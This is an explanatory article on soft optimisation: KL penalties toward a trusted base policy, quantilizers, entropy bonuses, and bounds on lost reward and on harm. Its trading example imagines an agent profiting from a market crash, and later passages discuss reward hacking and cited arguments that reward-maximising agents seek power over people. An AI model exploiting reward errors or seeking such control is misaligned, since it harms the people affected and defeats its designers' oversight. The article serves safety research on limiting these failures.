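# Soft optimisation against a trusted base policy: bounds on lost reward and on harm

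## What soft optimisation is and what is being bounded

Soft optimisation is a way of designing an agent to pursue a goal without maximising it. The agent favours actions that score well but stays close to a base policy, a reference way of behaving that its designers have some reason to trust. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and engineers routinely use one of them to fine-tune large language models. The theory consists largely of upper bounds on how much reward the agent gives up by staying close to the base policy and on how much harm it can do by moving away from it.

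An older, looser form of the idea is known in AI safety as "mild optimisation". *Soft optimizer*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, lists "soft optimisation" among about a dozen synonyms and gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops. It differs from a satisficer, which accepts any plan above some threshold, because a satisficer that requires a 0.95 chance of success can still choose an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance. It also differs from a low-impact agent, which can work as hard as possible to minimise its side effects, with strange results.

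### A trading agent

Suppose designers tell an agent to make money on the stock market, but their reward omits the harm of causing a crash. This example comes from *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcing work by its research fellow Jessica Taylor. An agent that maximises expected profit has no reason to avoid causing a profitable crash. But ordinary traders hardly ever crash markets, so an agent that stays close enough to their habits will seldom do so either, even without a rule against it.

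In an example with invented numbers, the agent has three actions. It can hold an index fund for a profit of $1 million, trade on company news for a profit of $2 million, or run a market-crashing scheme that earns it $5 million and costs everyone else $200 million. Ordinary traders hold the fund 70% of the time, trade on news 29.99% of the time, and run the scheme 0.01% of the time.

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. The traders' policy gives the scheme a probability of 0.0001. A reward is the number the agent receives for what it does, which here is the profit. Profit is a proxy reward because the designers also care about the cost to others. Their true utility is profit minus that cost, which is −195 for the scheme. The trusted policy is the traders' own. The base policy may be that same policy or only a statistical model of it, and the difference matters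 a good deal.

The standard model for a sequence of decisions is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. For the trader, the state is the portfolio with current prices, the action is an order, and the probabilities describe how prices then move. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a profit ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) also multiplies the discounted total by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 a steady profit of 1 per step has a value of 1 instead of 10. Comparing its bounds with those of other papers requires undoing that factor first.

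Two measures describe how a policy spreads its probability. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69 nats, for one that flips a fair coin. KL divergence compares two policies:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

An agent that always runs the crash scheme has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the traders, while one that always holds the index fund has a divergence of only 0.36 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence an observer can expect to gather, by watching the agent act, that π rather than π₀ is choosing the actions. The order of the two policies matters. In this order, the divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action to which π₀ gives zero probability, so a finite divergence means that π takes only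 actions π₀ could also take.

### The objective

The soft optimiser maximises

E[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where the expectation is over the agent's own actions and τ, the temperature, sets the price of each nat of divergence. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for a single decision in a few lines. Let π_τ(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Writing out KL(π‖π_τ) and rearranging gives

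E[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_τ. The KL-regularised optimum is therefore π_τ, which multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Because π_τ depends on the rewards and the temperature only through the ratio r/τ, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature. A value such as τ = 1 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

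For the trading agent the formula gives these results:

| Temperature | Chance of the crash scheme | Expected profit | Shortfall from the best possible profit | KL from traders (nats) | Expected cost to others | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (the traders) | 0.01% | 1.30 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.42 | 3.58 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.36% | 1.55 | 3.45 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
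| 0.5 | 9.3% | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 18.5 | −16.5 |
| 0 (pure maximisation) | 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 9.21 | 200 | −195 |

Profit rises all the way down the table. True utility rises very slightly and then collapses, which is the pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

In language-model fine-tuning, the "action" is a whole text, the base policy is the model before fine-tuning, and the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which texts people prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π_τ has the form of a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the evidence. They also give a reason for the penalty that applies even when the reward is accurate. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and a model that can produce only one text is of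 little use, however good that text is.

### Entropy regularisation as a special case

Many papers in reinforcement learning add a bonus for entropy and mention no base policy at all. They are using a uniform one. If π₀ gives each of |A| actions the probability 1/|A|, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log|A| = log|A| − H(π),

and the objective becomes E[r] + τH(π) − τ log|A|. The last term is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy is best. The same holds over many steps, as long as every state offers the same number of actions. A theorem about KL regularisation to a general π₀ thus covers entropy regularisation at once, while results for entropy alone need an extra argument before they apply to other base policies.

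An entropy bonus has the same algebra as a penalty for departing from a uniform base policy, but it does not give the safety of a trusted one. With a uniform base policy and τ = 1, the trading agent runs the crash scheme 94% of the time, against 0.36% when the base policy is that of the traders. The entropy bonus keeps behaviour varied, which does not prevent a crash when one in three available actions is the crash scheme. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) raises a related doubt about performance. It argues that pulling a policy towards uniform choice is hard to justify when the action space is large, and that a more informed default may serve better.

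### Penalty and constraint

A designer can keep the agent close to the base policy with a penalty or a constraint. A penalty fixes the temperature τ, and the agent diverges as far as the extra reward justifies. A constraint fixes a budget ε, and the agent maximises reward subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε. For a given reward function the two are largely interchangeable, since a binding budget corresponds to some temperature. In the table, a budget of 0.13 nats and a temperature of 1 produce the same policy. *Trust-PCL* (2017), a reinforcement-learning method, converts a budget to a penalty numerically. Given a target ε and episodes from a prior policy, it uses a line search to find the penalty coefficient whose optimal policy has a divergence closest to ε.

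A fixed penalty and a fixed budget give different results when the agent discovers something new. Suppose the crash scheme turns out to have a reward of 50 instead of 5. With a penalty of τ = 1 per nat, the agent now runs it almost with certainty, because the penalty for 9.2 nats is small compared with a gain of 48. Under a budget of 0.13 nats, the chance of the scheme cannot exceed about 3%, however large the reward. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem while training a language model. Once their agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty was "swamped and ignored", and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

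It matters that the KL budget covers the whole episode. Over a 256-token episode, 20 nats in total is less than 0.08 nats per token, while a budget set per step lets the total grow with the length of the task. It also matters which policy the KL divergence is measured against. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that an earlier method, TRPO, used a hard constraint because no single penalty coefficient worked well across problems, or even throughout one problem. But that constraint limits the distance between a policy and its own previous version, which steadies learning without limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates.

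A third way to stay close to the base policy is to use a q-quantilizer, which samples only from the top fraction q of the base policy's distribution, ranked by proxy reward, and so needs no temperature.

### Notation

From here on, π₀ is the base policy, τ is the weight of the entropy or KL penalty, and q is the quantilizer's fraction. Notation varies across the literature. Korbak and colleagues write β for the penalty weight, while Cohen and colleagues write β for the base policy and τ for the trusted policy. MIRI uses γ for the base distribution, but most of reinforcement learning uses it for the discount factor.

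### Reward gap and harm bound

The reward gap, R* − R(π_τ), is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve minus the expected reward of the soft policy, with the penalty term left out of both. It is the fourth column of the table. Müller and Cayci study it as the error that regularisation introduces. In their setting, the reward is correct and the penalty is there to help the learning algorithm, so a smaller gap is better.

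A harm bound limits the expected harm that the reward leaves out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes an unknown, non-negative cost function C whose average under a reference distribution, such as the distribution of human choices, is at most 1. The designer wants to limit the average of C under the agent's policy without knowing which actions carry the cost. The intuition behind the assumption, given in *When to use quantilization*, is that people who write a reward may forget some possible failures, but probably not the ones they frequently commit themselves. In the simplest case, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base policy.

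The guarantee depends on the hidden loss never being negative. If the reward also omits benefits of unlimited size, the base policy may do well on average only because of a few rare and enormously good actions, and any shift of probability away from those actions can lose an unlimited amount. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only exact imitation of the base policy keeps a guarantee in this setting. If hidden losses instead have a known ceiling, an agent may do best to maximise outright.

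A harm bound is also relative to the base policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which deals with language models that learn from automatic checkers of their answers, makes this point about reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. Staying close to the base policy limits how much the probability of hacking can change, so that probability is small only if it was already small under the base policy. The designer has to trust the distribution as a whole, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, though nobody has inspected any single apple. *Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected cost, and neither question has an easy answer.

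The two kinds of bound depend on different properties of π₀. The reward gap is small when π₀ has good coverage, meaning that it gives reasonable probability to the actions with the highest reward. Harm stays low when π₀ gives very little probability to harmful actions. In the trading example, the most profitable action is also the harmful one, so better coverage of it would reduce the reward gap but allow more harm.

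A small reward gap is therefore desirable only if the reward is right. Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which near-maximal reward is itself a warning sign, because optimising some of the features people care about can ruin the others, reward-optimal policies tend to seek power, and an agent that makes its long-run reward nearly certain must control whatever could interfere with it, including people. On that view, a designer should want a lower bound on the gap. Cohen and colleagues call keeping the agent away from near-maximal reward a bare minimum for safety in many settings. It doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that did something both harmful and low in reward would also have a large reward gap.

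Restricting the agent reduces performance when the reward is good. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a learned proxy reward accurate, but argues that it also limits how much the policy can learn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will perform significantly worse because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere, not only where there is danger, and suggests that they are probably not worth this loss. Whether that is right depends on the size of the reward gap, which for KL regularisation can be anything from negligible to nearly the whole benefit of optimising, depending on the temperature and how much probability π₀ gives the best actions.

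## The reward given up in a single decision

When an agent makes only one decision, the reward gap of KL regularisation has an exact formula, which follows from the KL-regularised optimum, π_τ(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ)/Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this is the only maximum, provided that Z is finite. Z is always finite when the number of actions is finite. With infinitely many actions, unbounded rewards can make Z infinite, and then the objective has no maximum.

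*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the exponential formula with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, traces it through control theory in the 2000s, and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### The gap as a sum of divergences

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_τ expresses each reward as τ log(π_τ(a)/π₀(a)) + τ log Z. Averaging this over any policy π gives

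E_π[r] = τ log Z + τ KL(π‖π₀) − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

For an optimal policy π*, the left side is R*, the best achievable reward. For π_τ it is the soft policy's reward, and the final term vanishes because π_τ has no divergence from itself. Subtracting the soft policy's reward from R* cancels log Z and leaves

R* − R(π_τ) = τ [KL(π*‖π₀) − KL(π*‖π_τ) − KL(π_τ‖π₀)].

In the trading example, the policy that maximises profit runs the crash scheme every time. At τ = 1, this policy has a divergence of 9.21 nats from the traders and 5.63 nats from the soft policy, while the soft policy has a divergence of 0.13 nats from the traders. The gap is 9.21 − 5.63 − 0.13 = 3.45, which matches the shortfall of $3.45 million calculated earlier from the profits.

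This gap is measured in plain reward, whereas work on learning algorithms often measures the shortfall in the penalised objective, which for a policy π equals τ KL(π‖π_τ). *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards, and notes that an algorithm with a very low total shortfall in the penalised objective may still not have the best possible total in plain reward. For example, an agent that plays π_τ from the start has zero penalised shortfall but loses the full reward gap in every round.

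### The coverage bound

KL divergences are never negative, so dropping the two subtracted terms gives an upper bound, τ KL(π*‖π₀). Müller and Cayci obtain the same bound without using the exponential formula. The policy π_τ maximises the penalised objective, so its score there is at least that of π*, which is R* − τ KL(π*‖π₀). Removing the penalty cannot lower the score of π_τ. This argument works for any non-negative penalty and does not use the rewards, so the bound is very general but often loose. It is especially loose at low temperatures, where the true gap shrinks much faster than τ.

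If several actions tie for best, there are many optimal policies, and the one closest to π₀ gives the lowest bound. Call the set of optimal actions A*. The closest optimal policy is π₀ restricted to A* and rescaled, which multiplies the probability of each optimal action by 1/π₀(A*). Its divergence from π₀ is therefore log(1/π₀(A*)), and

R* − R(π_τ) ≤ τ log(1/π₀(A*)).

With a uniform base policy and a single best action, π₀(A*) is 1/|A| and the bound becomes τ log|A|.

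The gap is also never more than R* − R(π₀), because the agent can always copy the base policy at no penalty and so never earns less reward than the base policy does. The coverage bound is tighter than this limit only when τ is below (R* − R(π₀))/log(1/π₀(A*)). For the trading agent, that threshold is 3.70/9.21, or about 0.40. At τ = 1 the coverage bound is $9.21 million, which is uninformative because the best and worst actions differ by only $4 million.

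### An example with a thousand actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. Its odds of picking the good action are exp(1/τ) times the odds under the base policy. The expected reward it gives up is the probability that it picks any other action.

| Base policy's probability of the good action | Temperature | Reward gap | Coverage bound |
|---|---|---|---|
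| 0.1% (uniform) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% (uniform) | 0.145 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% (uniform) | 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Under the uniform base policy, the odds of choosing the good action are 1 to 999, and soft optimisation multiplies them by exp(1/τ). At τ = 1/ln 1000, or about 0.145, this factor is exactly 1,000 and the agent chooses the good action about half the time. At τ = 0.2 the factor is only about 148, and the agent gives up most of the available reward. With a base policy that already chooses the good action 10% of the time, the agent loses only about 0.06 in reward at the same temperature.

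The number of actions affects the gap only through coverage, the probability that the base policy gives to good actions. In the rows where the base policy gives the good action 10%, the other 90% could be spread over 999 useless actions or 999 million, and the gap would be the same. It would also be the same for a uniform base policy if 100 of the 1,000 actions had reward 1. The number of actions appears in the bound for a uniform base policy only because each added useless action takes some probability away from the good one.

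With a uniform base policy, the temperature needed to keep the gap at a given size depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. In this example, keeping the gap at 0.01 requires a temperature of 0.087 for a thousand actions and 0.054 for a million. With 10% coverage, a temperature of 0.147 is low enough for any number of actions.

An entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform base policy, makes behaviour depend on how the designers list the actions. With an entropy bonus at τ = 1, the trading agent with three actions runs the crash scheme 94% of the time. If the designers replace "hold an index fund" with 998 separate orders for equivalent funds, it runs the scheme only 5% of the time, although nothing about the market has changed. With the traders' own policy as the base, the chance of a crash stays at 0.36% when the 70% probability of holding the index fund is divided among the 998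 orders.

### Near-optimal actions and continuous choices

Often the base policy gives the single best action almost no probability but gives plenty to actions that are nearly as good. The coverage bound then overstates the loss. A better bound comes from comparing π_τ with the base policy restricted to A_ε, the set of actions whose reward is within ε of the best. That restricted policy gives up at most ε, and its divergence from π₀ is log(1/π₀(A_ε)), so the same argument as before gives

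R* − R(π_τ) ≤ ε + τ log(1/π₀(A_ε)).

This bound holds for every ε, so one can choose the ε that makes it lowest. Suppose that 99 of the useless actions in the last example had reward 0.95 instead of 0. With a uniform base policy and τ = 0.1, counting only the best action still gives a bound of 0.69, but also counting the 99 others (ε = 0.05) lowers it to 0.05 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.28. For the trading agent at τ = 0.5, counting news trading as near-optimal (ε = 3) lowers the bound from 4.61 to 3.60, compared with a true gap of 2.94.

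When the choices are continuous, only this version is usable. Suppose an agent can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, the base policy is uniform, and the reward is 1 minus the distance from the best setting, 0.5. The best setting has probability zero, so the original bound is infinite. But the settings within ε of the best have a total probability of 2ε, so the gap is at most ε + τ log(1/(2ε)). This bound is smallest at ε = τ. For τ = 0.01, it is 0.049, while the true gap is about 0.01.

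If there are ten dials and the reward depends on whichever is furthest from its best setting, all ten must be close at once, so the probability of a near-optimal choice falls to (2ε)^10. The bound rises to 0.26 and the true gap to about 0.1. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of things the agent has to get right, even though a single dial already has infinitely many possible settings.

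### How tight the bound is

No general argument can remove the logarithm. Take a uniform base policy over N actions, one with reward d and the rest with reward 0. The gap is

d (N − 1)/(N − 1 + exp(d/τ)).

If d is small the agent has little to lose, and if d is large it almost always picks the good action. The gap is largest in between, where the good action is worth a lot but the agent still usually misses it. Setting d = τ(ln N − ln ln N) makes exp(d/τ) equal to N/ln N, and the gap is then about

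τ (ln N − ln ln N)/(1 + 1/ln N).

The ratio of this gap to the bound τ ln N tends to 1 as N grows, so the bound is tight to leading order. Convergence is slow, and the gap in this construction is 63% of the bound for a thousand actions and 76% for a million.

The worst case can also be calculated exactly. If the base policy gives the optimal actions a total probability p, the largest gap that any set of rewards can produce is τw, where w solves w exp(w) = (1 − p)/(p e). This gap occurs when the reward of every inferior action is τ(1 + w) below the best. For p = 0.001 the largest gap is 4.42τ, compared with a simple bound of 6.91τ. For p = 0.1 it is 1.10τ, compared with 2.30τ. At the levels of coverage a designer would hope for, the simple bound can therefore be about twice the largest possible gap.

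The logarithm also appears in the bounds for other selection rules. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) studied how smooth any rule for turning the values of d options into probabilities can be if it must keep the expected gap below δ. A rule is smooth if small changes in the values change the probabilities only a little. The exponential rule keeps the gap below δ at a temperature of δ/log d, and its sensitivity is then less than 2 log d/δ. They proved that with four or more options, any rule with the same guarantee must have a sensitivity above (log d − 2)/(4δ), if the change in probabilities is measured by KL divergence or a related measure. The exponential rule's sensitivity is therefore within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

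If change is measured by adding up the absolute changes in the values and in the probabilities, a piecewise-linear rule from Epasto and colleagues avoids the logarithm. It also never picks an option more than δ below the best. The exponential rule does not guarantee this, because it gives every option some probability. But these rules have no base policy, so they offer no way to stay close to trusted behaviour.

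### Language models and entropy bonuses

The number of actions and the coverage of good ones differ most when the actions are texts. A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000^100 possible actions, so log|A| is 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082 nats. Suppose one text has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. An agent with a uniform base policy will miss the good text almost every time unless τ is below about 1/1,082, or 0.0009. Around that value, raising τ by less than 1% reduces the chance of producing the good text from 99% to 1%.

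A temperature that low barely restrains the agent. At τ = 0.0009, a text that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 67,000 times as likely. A uniform base policy is useless here, since the agent either ignores the reward or nearly maximises it. An ordinary language model is a much better base policy. If it answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the coverage term is only 4.6 nats, and at τ = 0.1 the reward gap is below 0.005.

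Some training methods for language models nonetheless include an entropy bonus, mainly to keep the model exploring. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, argued that the size of the response space explains why such bonuses help in robotics and games but do little for language models. The argument rests on a bound for training that has nearly converged, in the sense that the gradient of the entropy-regularised objective has length at most g. For responses of H tokens, with λ as the temperature, the reward gap is at most

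g²/(2λC) + λH log(|A|/|A*_H|^(1/H)),

where |A| is the size of the vocabulary, |A*_H| is the number of optimal responses, and C depends on the policy. The logarithmic term equals λ log(|A|^H/|A*_H|), which is the coverage bound for a uniform base policy over whole responses. Without the bonus, the bound is proportional to g instead of g². The bonus thus reduces the error from incomplete training but adds a bias that grows with the length of the response and the rarity of good ones.

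The bound may not guarantee much in practice. C contains the square of the smallest probability the model gives any token, divided by the number of texts the model could reach. This quantity is tiny when the vocabulary is large, which may make the training term enormous.

Shen tested the claim about rare optimal actions on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions and a single step. Between 1 and 15 actions had reward 1, another 500 had reward 0.2, and the rest had reward 0. The initial policy slightly favoured the rewarded actions, to imitate a pre-trained model. Over 20 runs, an entropy bonus improved on plain training when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but not when there were 5 or fewer.

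This result supports the claim that entropy bonuses fail when good actions are rare, but it doesn't show that the bias is the reason. A grid search chose temperatures of 0.0005 to 0.0007 for the bonus, and at those values the bias is at most 0.008 on a reward of 1. By the formula for π_τ, even a temperature of 0.05 would reduce the reward by less than 0.001 after training fully converged. The difficulty is more likely in reaching convergence, because an agent that samples 64 actions at a time seldom sees the good ones, and the bonus spreads extra probability over nearly 100,000 useless actions as well as the good ones.

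The proposed remedy, AEnt, computes entropy for the bonus only over the model's more probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. During training, it also raises the bonus's coefficient when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range. Shen compared AEnt with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus. The table gives the average score over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

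| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-math-1.5b | 31.7 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5b | 50.3 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-math-7b | 35.9 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

The ordinary bonus adds less than one point to GRPO. AEnt adds 1.8 points for the first model and about 2.8 for each of the other two. On the smaller Qwen model, AEnt reached GRPO's best score in 35 hours of GPU time instead of 57, although it took 69 hours to reach its own best. These gains are modest and have no error bars. For the two smaller models, the scores come from the checkpoint with the highest average on the test benchmarks. In a separate comparison, a constant coefficient gave AEnt about the same score as an adjustable one, but longer responses.

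The coverage bound probably doesn't explain these gains either. AEnt leaves out the least probable 33% of tokens in two of the three experiments and 25% in the other. If these are percentages of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, leaving out a third lowers log|A| by only 0.4 nats out of about 11.5. Whether the bias was large to begin with depends on whether the bonus sums or averages entropy over tokens. With a coefficient of 0.002, responses of 3,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bias bound is about 71 for a sum, which the theory uses, and about 0.02 for an average. The target range of 0.15 to 0.24 nats looks more like an average. Shen acknowledges that the clamped entropy has no theoretical analysis yet.

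Other researchers have found ordinary entropy bonuses just as hard to set. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes this difficulty to large action spaces and long responses. It reports that entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose uncontrollably at a coefficient of 0.005, but not at 0.001. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. It discusses a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below a threshold. The abrupt change in the 100-token example may be a simplified version of this sensitivity, though real training has more graded rewards and never reaches the exact optimum. According to *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), researchers still debate whether this kind of training needs an entropy bonus.

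### Separating the penalty from the number of actions

Another response is to keep the uniform base policy and correct the temperature for the number of actions. In *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) propose dividing τ by the range of the penalty, the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. For entropy the range is log|A|, so the bound for a single decision changes from τ log|A| to τ, whatever the number of actions.

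They are mainly concerned with problems in which some states offer more actions than others, so no single temperature is right. In their simplest example, an agent can finish at once or go to a second state that offers n ways to finish, and every way of finishing earns the same reward. With an ordinary entropy bonus, the agent finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1). If n is 99, it takes the longer route 99% of the time, only because that route offers more choices and so more entropy. After the correction, the agent finishes at once a third of the time for any n.

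Mohammadpour and colleagues tested the correction on several tasks. In one, an agent had to cross a grid from corner to corner and lost 1 point per step. At a fixed temperature of 0.4, the uncorrected agent took extremely long to cross once the grid had more than six dimensions, while the corrected one stayed fairly close to the shortest path. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the correction left rewards unchanged or improved them. In a drug-design task, where the agent builds molecules from fragments, the correction gave a higher median reward than either the uncorrected method or a specialised alternative. The uncorrected agent had favoured partial molecules that could be extended in many ways.

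The correction also matters for methods that adjust the temperature automatically to hit an entropy target. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, sets the target at minus the number of action dimensions. If a robot has one control that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest entropy is ln 0.01, or −4.6 nats, which is below the target of −1. No policy can reach the target, so the temperature rises without limit and learning fails. Changing the units of the control can cause this. Mohammadpour and colleagues therefore set the target relative to the highest entropy the action space allows.

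This correction is sensible for a designer who wants a consistent trade-off between reward and variety. But it reduces the reward gap by weakening the penalty and does not improve coverage. In the example with 1,000 actions, a nominal temperature of 0.2 becomes an actual temperature of 0.029, and the agent then picks the good action almost every time.

That would be dangerous with a trusted base policy. Mohammadpour and colleagues work out the KL case only for a uniform policy. For a general π₀, the range of KL(π‖π₀) is log(1/p_min), where p_min is the base policy's smallest non-zero probability. In the trading example, p_min is the probability of the crash scheme, and the range is 9.21 nats. Dividing a temperature of 1 by this range gives 0.11, which raises the chance of the scheme from 0.36% to almost 100%. If the traders were more careful to avoid crashes, p_min would be smaller and the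 corrected penalty would be even weaker.

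## The reward given up over many steps

An agent that makes many decisions pays the penalty at every one of them. With a discount factor γ, it maximises

E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − τ KL(π(·|s_t)‖π₀(·|s_t)))],

where t counts steps from zero and the expectation is over the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes there. The soft value V(s) is the highest total that any policy can achieve from state s, with the penalty included.

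### The soft Bellman equation

Soft values break the long problem into single decisions. If the agent already knows the soft value of every state it might reach next, then taking action a in state s is worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where P(s'|s,a) is the probability that s' comes next. The agent then has a one-step problem with Q in place of the reward, and the one-step solution applies:

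π_τ(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ),

V(s) = τ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

The formulas for Q and V together are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same except that V(s) is the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) reports that researchers have derived versions of the soft equation several times since 1996. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that it has exactly one solution. Each time the equation is applied, starting from any guess at the values, the largest error is multiplied by at most γ.

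Soft values account for future penalties, so two states with the same best reward can have different soft values. Suppose a trader picks one of two markets and then makes one trade, and a good trade earns 1 in either market. The base policy picks each market half the time. It makes a good trade 50% of the time in market A but only 0.1% of the time in market B. At τ = 0.2, with no discounting, the soft value is 0.86 for market A and 0.03 for market B. Zhang (2026) warns in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that putting other values into the exponential formula generally gives a different policy. The table shows the results when the trader uses other values to choose the market but still follows the soft policy when making the trade.

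| Values used to choose the market | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values | 0.86 | 0.03 | 98.5% | 0.98 |
| Best achievable rewards | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Base policy's expected rewards | 0.5 | 0.001 | 92.4% | 0.93 |

A trader who compares the markets only by their best achievable reward cannot tell them apart, and half the time ends up in a market where the penalty makes the good trade hard to reach.

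Soft values can differ from the reward a policy earns, however. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) uses an entropy bonus, which makes the soft maximum at each state up to τ log|A| higher than the true maximum. With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the soft values can reach 100 + 230τ, although no policy can earn more than 100. A KL penalty to a uniform base policy gives the same behaviour but lowers every soft value by 230τ.

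### A bound proportional to the temperature

Let R(π) be a policy's expected discounted reward without the penalty, and let

D(π‖π₀) = E_π[Σ γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π₀(·|s_t))]

be its discounted divergence from the base policy. The penalised score is then R(π) − τD(π‖π₀). The proof that Müller and Cayci give for the coverage bound never uses the number of decisions, so it carries over in three lines:

R* − τD(π*‖π₀) = penalised score of π*

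≤ penalised score of π_τ

≤ R(π_τ).

The first inequality holds because π_τ has the highest penalised score of any policy, and the second because the penalty is never negative. Rearranging gives

R* − R(π_τ) ≤ τD(π*‖π₀).

D counts only the states that the optimal policy visits, so a base policy that behaves badly elsewhere does not raise the bound, as long as it gives good actions reasonable probability along the optimal route. The proof also works with any other policy π in place of π*, which gives a gap of at most R* − R(π) + τD(π‖π₀). This is useful when a policy slightly worse than π* is much closer to the base.

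With a uniform base policy, an optimal policy that always takes a single action has a divergence of log|A| in every state. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

R* − R(π_τ) ≤ τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

For a task of H steps without discounting, the weights add up to H and the bound is Hτ log|A|. This has the same form as the discounted bound because discounting is equivalent to stopping at a random time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes discounting as a probability of 1 − γ at each step that the process ends in a state with no further reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent makes 100 decisions on average before that happens.

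Suppose there are ten actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The highest possible total is 100, and the bound on the loss is 100 × ln 10 × τ, or about 230τ. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the designer needs τ ≤ 0.0043. At that temperature, if one action's Q-value is only 0.02 higher than another's, the base policy's odds between the two are multiplied by about 100 in its favour, so the agent is close to pure maximisation. A better base policy allows a much higher temperature.

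| Base policy's chance of an optimal action at each step | Bound on the gap | Highest temperature that guarantees a loss of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | 230τ | 0.0043 |
| 50% | 69τ | 0.014 |
| 90% | 10.5τ | 0.095 |
| 99% | 1.0τ | 1.0 |

### How the reward is spread over the task

The effect of a long horizon H depends on when the reward arrives. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the total available reward and the bound on lost reward grow with H at the same rate, so the guaranteed fraction stays the same. If the task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, the temperature has to fall in proportion to 1/H to keep that fraction the same.

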